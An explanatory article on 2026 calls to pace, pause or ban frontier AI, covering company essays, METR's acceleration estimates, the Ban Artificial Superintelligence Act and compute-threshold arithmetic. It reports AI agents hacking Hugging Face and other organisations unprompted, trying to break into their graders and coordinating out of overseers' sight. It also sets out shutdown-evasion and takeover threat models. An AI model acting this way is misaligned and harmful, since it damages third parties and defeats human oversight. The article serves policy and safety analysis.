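# Calls to slow AI development, and who should take part in negotiating the rules

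## How the calls for a slowdown arose and what they ask for

Calls to slow AI development are requests for companies, governments or both to build more capable AI systems more slowly. Researchers and campaigners made the best-known early call in 2023. In 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies took up the idea, while the US president and other industry leaders opposed it. Some supporters want to limit the speed of development, some want to pause it, and others want governments to ban a kind of system that nobody has built yet. They also disagree about who should help write the rules.

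### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes such models as large systems that can handle the most complex tasks. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini.

Work on a new model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network a vast amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the network predicts well what comes next. Further training then shapes the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. Legislators often use it to define which models a rule covers, because more compute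 has generally produced more capable models and developers know roughly in advance how much they will use. Alignment is the work of making a model behave according to human intentions and values.

An AI company's staff may use a finished model for months before customers can, often to help build the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026, all already in use inside the company. A slowdown can therefore apply to training, internal use or public release, and a rule that covers only release does not restrict training or internal use.

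Internal use matters because of recursive self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said that the company had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also used the term more loosely, for AI's growing ability to help build the next generation, and in September he wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are consistent because only the June definition requires AI to do the work without humans.

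### From the 2023 letter to the essays of 30 November 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said developers and independent experts should use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop voluntarily. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Governments turned instead to voluntary commitments from companies and to an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

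On 22 October 2025, the same institute published a shorter and more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and public figures from opposite ends of American politics.

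Until then, most of the pressure had come from outside the companies. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing the technology would probably be good if anyone could do it effectively. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter. During an evaluation the same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets and that they also tried to break into the software that was grading them. He concedes that the episode hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable group of agents with the same faults. Other companies, including Anthropic, had less severe incidents.

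In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reported, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, disagreed. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. In the midterm elections on 3 November, voters chose the Congress that will sit from January 2027.

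Two essays appeared on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law and described steps that Anthropic was taking without one. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic had listed on the stock market eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. OpenAI published the other essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

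### Four requests under one name

The mildest request is to build the means of slowing down later, without slowing training, internal use or release today. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning in its June report that a meaningful slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each must be able to check that the others have stopped. Nobody can check this at present. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that continued in secret could take the lead. So the work to do now is on verification, including the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom some bank regulators place inside banks.

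Pacing goes further and limits how fast development continues. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He says explicitly that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November proposals would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency extended the period, before using a much more capable new model internally to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. That rule alone would not delay sales to customers. Amodei would let the agency set the capability thresholds at which safety measures must have caught up, and he suggests no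 values.

OpenAI's proposal, which is harder to classify, would also make progress past each capability threshold depend on proven safeguards, but it adds a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would be raised as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer that reached it would have to stop, perhaps for a long time, even if it had approached at a modest speed. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a gauge of how well a model predicts text, but they don't specify what figure would count as too high.

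A pause stops specified work and ends when stated conditions are met. The standard example is the 2023 letter, which covered training models above a certain level but not models already on sale. It asked for at least six months, and governments would have had to decide what to do if the safety protocols were not ready by then. A single company can also pause, as OpenAI did in September. Anthropic's delay is close to a pause, since it holds back one piece of work and Amodei says he will extend it if safety progress by January does not satisfy the company. He nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", by which he means halting all of it. Arguments about whether someone supports "a pause" are often about how much work would stop, and at how many companies.

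A ban forbids a class of system outright. The 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company could not train a superintelligent model even for its own use. Work on less capable systems could continue. Like a pause, the ban could end under stated conditions, but it has no set length, and those who want to build superintelligence must first persuade both scientists and the public. It is hard to identify which systems the ban would cover, because there is no agreed test for telling, before a training run begins, whether the resulting model would surpass people in most fields.

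### Is development speeding up?

Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build it. Companies hold most of the evidence on this. The best outside check so far comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that there were about fifteen interviews and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

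METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmark tests into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, but stressed how uncertain that share was. In informal polls,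 Anthropic employees said that the newest model made them around twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

The headline figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work, and progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods, and falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR suggested that the lower number may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most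 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details could help others go faster. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added METR's evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

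In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI, which is compatible with METR's finding. METR's factor of 1.9 measures the whole acceleration, whatever its cause, while Anthropic was asking how much AI alone had contributed and whether the effect had lasted. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, so if AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7. By METR's central figures, AI's contribution is also less than a doubling.

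The two organisations also used different data. According to Infobae, the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

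*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The data are too uncertain to show whether AI's contribution is above or below a factor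 of two, but they support the more modest claim that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is probably the main reason. It is much less clear whether the same is true at other companies, since METR had this kind of access only at Anthropic.

### The kinds of rule at issue

A slowdown could be based on anything from a promise to a criminal law. Courts will not enforce a voluntary accord, such as the one signed at the White House, so companies can choose how far to honour it. A code of practice is a more detailed set of commitments, often tied to a law. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

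An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It is quick to issue, but it can place duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president the power, and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs using more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

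A federal statute needs the approval of both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. It can create an agency, require licences and set penalties, and it lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. States can also legislate. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Congress can preempt state laws, so a weak federal statute could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

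## The case for a pause or a ban on superintelligence

The main argument for having governments pause frontier AI or ban superintelligence is that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and that the loss could be irreversible if such a system escaped control. Supporters also argue that competing companies will not stop by themselves, so governments must stop them. The evidence for these premises varies widely in quality.

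### Nobody knows how to control a far more capable system

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out a version of this premise in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine that pursues an objective well will also pursue whatever helps it succeed, such as acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off. If the objective differs from what people want, a more capable machine produces a worse outcome, even without malice.

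Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, call for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe AI systems as grown rather than designed, because developers cannot write in a goal or reliably check which goal a system has acquired in training. A model may behave well in training because good behaviour scores well, then behave differently once it has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to pursue aims that nobody chose and to take the resources people need to live. Yudkowsky had already called for a halt in *TIME* in March 2023, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

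Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argue more from recent events. Their press release of 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites July's attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is also getting harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

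These events are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain the systems they already have. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, since people did regain control, and they don't show whether better methods could work. The case for a pause requires only the claim that nobody has such methods now, while the case for a permanent ban requires the stronger claim that either nobody will ever find them or people should not build superintelligence even if they can control it.

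### The loss could be irreversible

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment would have to work the first time. Engineers usually learn from failure, as when investigators find the cause of a plane crash and manufacturers change the design. But a superintelligent system might copy itself across networks, anticipate attempts to shut it down and leave nobody in a position to try again. Russell told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette".

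Smaller disasters might come first and give people a chance to react. In Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, say they expect this. They give the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million, after which the American and Chinese presidents negotiate. If the brothers are right, irreversible loss is less likely to happen without warning. But a government that waits for such an accident is betting that it will be bad enough to force a deal and still leave people in control.

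People inside the companies consider the danger high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes him alongside similar warnings. Such figures are personal judgments, with no past cases to check them against.

The case for a pause can hold even if the probability of catastrophe is much lower. A pause is justified if *r* × *L* > *C*, where *r* is the amount by which it reduces that probability, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe and *C* is the loss from delay. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. Most of the disagreement is therefore about *r*. A pause might reduce the probability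 very little if it only delayed the same catastrophe by two years, or if only the more careful developers observed it.

### Competing companies will not stop by themselves

Several leaders of these companies have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release for an earlier Sanders bill, collects their statements. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries also did.

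No company can meet these conditions alone. If its leaders would willingly stop as long as their rivals did too, they mainly need assurance that the others will stop, which a law could provide. If each company would secretly prefer to carry on while its rivals stopped, the law also needs inspections and penalties. Sanders and Casar assume the second case. In their September release, they list promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if it outran their safeguards, and complain that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

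That complaint is now too sweeping, given OpenAI's pause later in September and Anthropic's delay in November. But neither company has given up trying to build more capable models, which is all the premise requires.

Sanders compares the companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should brake and not just ease off the accelerator. The journalist Garrison Lovely has a different reason for wanting to stop. In Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, he writes that he used to recommend building a "pause button", roughly what more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for in their July letter. He now considers that inadequate because he objects to the goal itself, which he describes as replacing people with machines. He would object even if the machines were aligned, since despots could own them. His argument supports a permanent ban better than the argument from control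 does, but it depends on a judgment about what kind of society people should want, which safety research cannot settle.

### The nuclear freeze as a model

The American campaign group Irreplaceable is trying to build a mass movement around both kinds of objection. It wants ordinary people to have "a say" in how and where AI is used, "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown", by which it means preventing systems that pose existential risks. It called a national walkout for 20 October with partners including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement. In the week of 4 December, the group launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, the Associated Press reported. Phil Aroneanu, its executive director, says Congress moves slowly and a pause would give it time to write good law.

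The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In 1980, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, adapted from Lovely's book, describes how activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts, where 59 per cent of voters backed it even though Ronald Reagan carried the same districts. Later ballots reached about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York. Forsberg thought the plan would be popular because it applied to both sides and was simple enough for people to support without understanding missile ranges.

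Irreplaceable says that afterwards "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", which compresses the history. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but neither government froze its arsenal, and new American missiles arrived in Europe that autumn. A treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles came in 1987, and historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer dismissed the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The record is better evidence that the campaign could change public opinion than that a freeze works as policy.

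The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses another nuclear precedent to argue against a pause. Five states had recognised nuclear arsenals when the non-proliferation treaty took effect, and four more have acquired the bomb since. Nine is far fewer than the 15 to 25 nuclear powers that President Kennedy warned in 1963 could exist by the 1970s. But a ban on superintelligence may have to meet a higher standard, because by its supporters' own reasoning a single violation could be fatal.

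The campaign's timetable is also hard to reconcile with the urgency of its warnings. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* calls for the group to convene a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and win federal legislation in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. A movement may need that long, but if AI begins to build its own successors before then, the rules would come too late to prevent the danger they are meant to address.

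Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Ansari is an original sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence. When Sanders announced it on 3 September, he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass Congress.

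The Act combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause applies to "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody may train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that is still unreleased. The pause ends once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has established the required safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

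The ban would continue after the pause. It covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and any AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. The House bill would also restrict systems that could help create such an AI. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, adds that the United States would have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

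Under the bill, a person who recklessly breaks certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and end its business permanently.

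### What a threshold of 10^25 operations would catch

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about twice the bill's threshold, to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022. If a developer publishes enough detail about a model, the total can be estimated at roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would cover that model too.

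DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet it beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests because its developers had found ways to get more from each operation.

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then after *t* years a training run of 10^25 operations achieves what would have taken 3^*t* × 10^25 at the start. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models. To keep catching models of the same capability, it would have to fall by two thirds every year.

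| Years after the start | Operations that a 10^25 run is worth by the starting year's methods | Threshold needed to catch the same capability |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

At this rate, developers could match GPT-4 with less than 10^25 operations about eight months after OpenAI trained it. Four years after training, they would need about 2.5 × 10^23, one fortieth of the threshold. The starting threshold therefore matters less than it appears to. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill, sets its threshold at 10^26, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket, but about two years of efficiency gains would offset the tenfold gap between the bills.

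The Sanders and Casar bill deals with this by having the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year, but someone must first measure how quickly algorithms are improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, cutting the threshold to a third each year would roughly keep pace. But the plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. After three years, the right threshold could be from 6 to nearly 150 times lower than at the start.

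Lowering the threshold also brings in models that have little to do with superintelligence. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train. The original threshold would not cover it, but the one in the table's third year would. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute. Adjusting the threshold annually would make the rule last longer, but the department would still need to test what models can do.

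### Is the definition too vague?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already narrowed the bill's definition of superintelligence once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system as good as people at translation, programming and legal research might have qualified. The definition in the announcement of the bill's introduction covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

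That still does not settle whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert, which domains count, or how to test for the ability to disempower humanity without creating that danger. The restriction on systems that could help create superintelligence is even harder to apply, because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. S. 2938 adds long-term autonomous operation to its definition, which gives evaluators another trait to look for but no way to measure it.

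Supporters can reply that Congress often leaves technical terms to an expert agency, and that the pause depends on a number of operations, which a company can calculate. This reply works well for the pause but is less convincing for the ban, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to give fair notice of what it forbids. With prison terms of up to 20 years at stake, the department would need to publish tests before prosecutors could safely rely on the definition.

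### Could the pause last indefinitely?

The condition for ending the pause sets no deadline, so the pause could drag on. A president could leave posts in the department empty, few federal agencies are ever literally fully staffed, and the rules could take years to write. But a president who wanted the pause to end could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

Supporters might answer that this is an administrative condition a willing government can meet, unlike the scientific consensus and public support that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. Congress could also set a limit. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of Berkeley describe a stop of about ten years that they and more than two dozen other researchers proposed in October. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead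 make chips that can only run existing ones. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a US-Chinese pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

A fixed time limit addresses the complaint about duration but creates a problem for the argument from control, because safety research may not finish on schedule. The Act's ban is stricter than the one in the 2025 statement, since Congress would have to change the law to lift it.

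### Would people lose the benefits of AI?

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". He argued in the statement from ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

Supporters of a pause usually reply that people would keep the AI they already have. Semafor's columnist thinks current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres. Under Fithian and Holliday's plan, chips would keep running existing models efficiently. Many specialised scientific models also fall far below 10^25 operations.

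This reply is weaker for the Act's pause than for pauses in general. If nobody may modify or fine-tune a covered model, a hospital could not have one retrained on its own records, and a developer might be unable to repair a safety flaw in a model already on sale. The department or Congress could make exceptions for such work, but those exceptions would not help patients who die during the pause because their treatment depends on a model nobody has trained yet. Supporters have to argue that the pause would prevent a greater loss than those deaths, so the dispute returns to how much a pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe.

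## The case for slowing down without stopping

Supporters of pacing accept that safety research is falling behind, but want to slow development rather than stop it. They argue that extra time lowers the risk only if researchers use it well, and that researchers learn most from studying capable models. The main statements of this position are a letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, two essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

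### The employees' letter of July 2026

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that people could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI does much of the research. By the time thezvi wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed.

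The letter does not call for a slowdown yet. An employee who thinks the present speed is right could sign it, as long as they want governments to be able to slow development later. thezvi takes the number of signatures as proof that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the result. The letter is fairly good evidence of their expectations but weaker evidence of their fears, since people also prepare for things they think unlikely.

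Some people in the field wanted more than the letter asked for. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post of 8 August, argues for slowing down now. The main concern is that very rapid technological change will strain already fragile social institutions. The post also points out that the two leading companies are under pressure from competition and from debts they must repay to justify their valuations.

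The debate over the letter grew more heated in August, when people learned more about the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found this out only after the attack. This was a failure of ordinary supervision, which a company could improve with more time and staff, without any breakthrough in alignment.

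### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense at the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were barely capable of deception or cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. In his September essay, Amodei estimates that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers would also use the time to run their operations more carefully, test models for longer and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

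He also saw the matter as urgent because he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, but his claim that the whole industry has the problem is better supported. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several disclosures. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked a company during a test, and Google reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

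His plan had three steps, which need not happen in strict order. The first was for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Rivals could then believe a company that promised to slow down. Anthropic immediately committed to this step on its own, and OpenAI followed. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received everything "employee-like access" implies, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. The many redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show how much this can limit what the public learns.

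In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to start on voluntary standards while legislators work. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree.

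In the third step, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Meanwhile, the United States would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protect its models against theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a model on their answers. Altman said he agreed about the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

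### Five principles for a federal law

In his November essay, Amodei turns much of this plan into an outline for legislation. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds tied to safety.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal for a law that would require companies to assess each new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally. The assessments would cover risks from alignment, monitoring and security, and companies would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test the model. Every frontier company would also have to accept embedded evaluators, who could compare its reports with what its staff do.

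These measures mostly produce information. thezvi supports them but doubts that they would restrain a company acting in bad faith, because it is hard to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already has one document to satisfy California's SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. Tests are also weak if a model can fail them without consequences.

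Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. His proposed capability thresholds would make this more systematic. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants to stop models that pass a threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A developer that improved its safeguards quickly could therefore continue at nearly the same speed as before.

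Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research and development. A regulator can measure compute without judging whether a model is safe. A threshold rule requires that judgment, and Lifland thinks risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over it. But a cap would slow every company equally, however good its safeguards, and would not by itself stop anyone from deploying a dangerous model they had already built.

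Amodei would make the federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied with the federal law could still be sued for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### How much would a waiting period slow development?

AI already helps to build AI, so a law that forbade all recursive self-improvement would also forbid routine work, such as using a model to write code that filters data. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between such work and a model that builds its successor alone. He proposes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares this period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

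Suppose a company needs four months to produce a generation of models, so it produces three generations a year. If a 60-day wait delays the next generation by the full 60 days, each cycle grows from about 122 days to 182, and the company produces two generations a year. With a 90-day wait, the cycle is about 212 days, or 1.7 generations a year.

In practice the company would lose much less time, because its work would overlap with the wait. Staff could still prepare data, run experiments and use the previous model. They would lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with its predecessor. During a wait of *w* days, the company completes work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait sets it back by:

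delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The table applies this to the same four-month generation. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait | Generations a year with a wait of 60 to 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days | 2.8 to 2.7 |
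| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days | 2.6 to 2.4 |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days | 2.4 to 2.2 |
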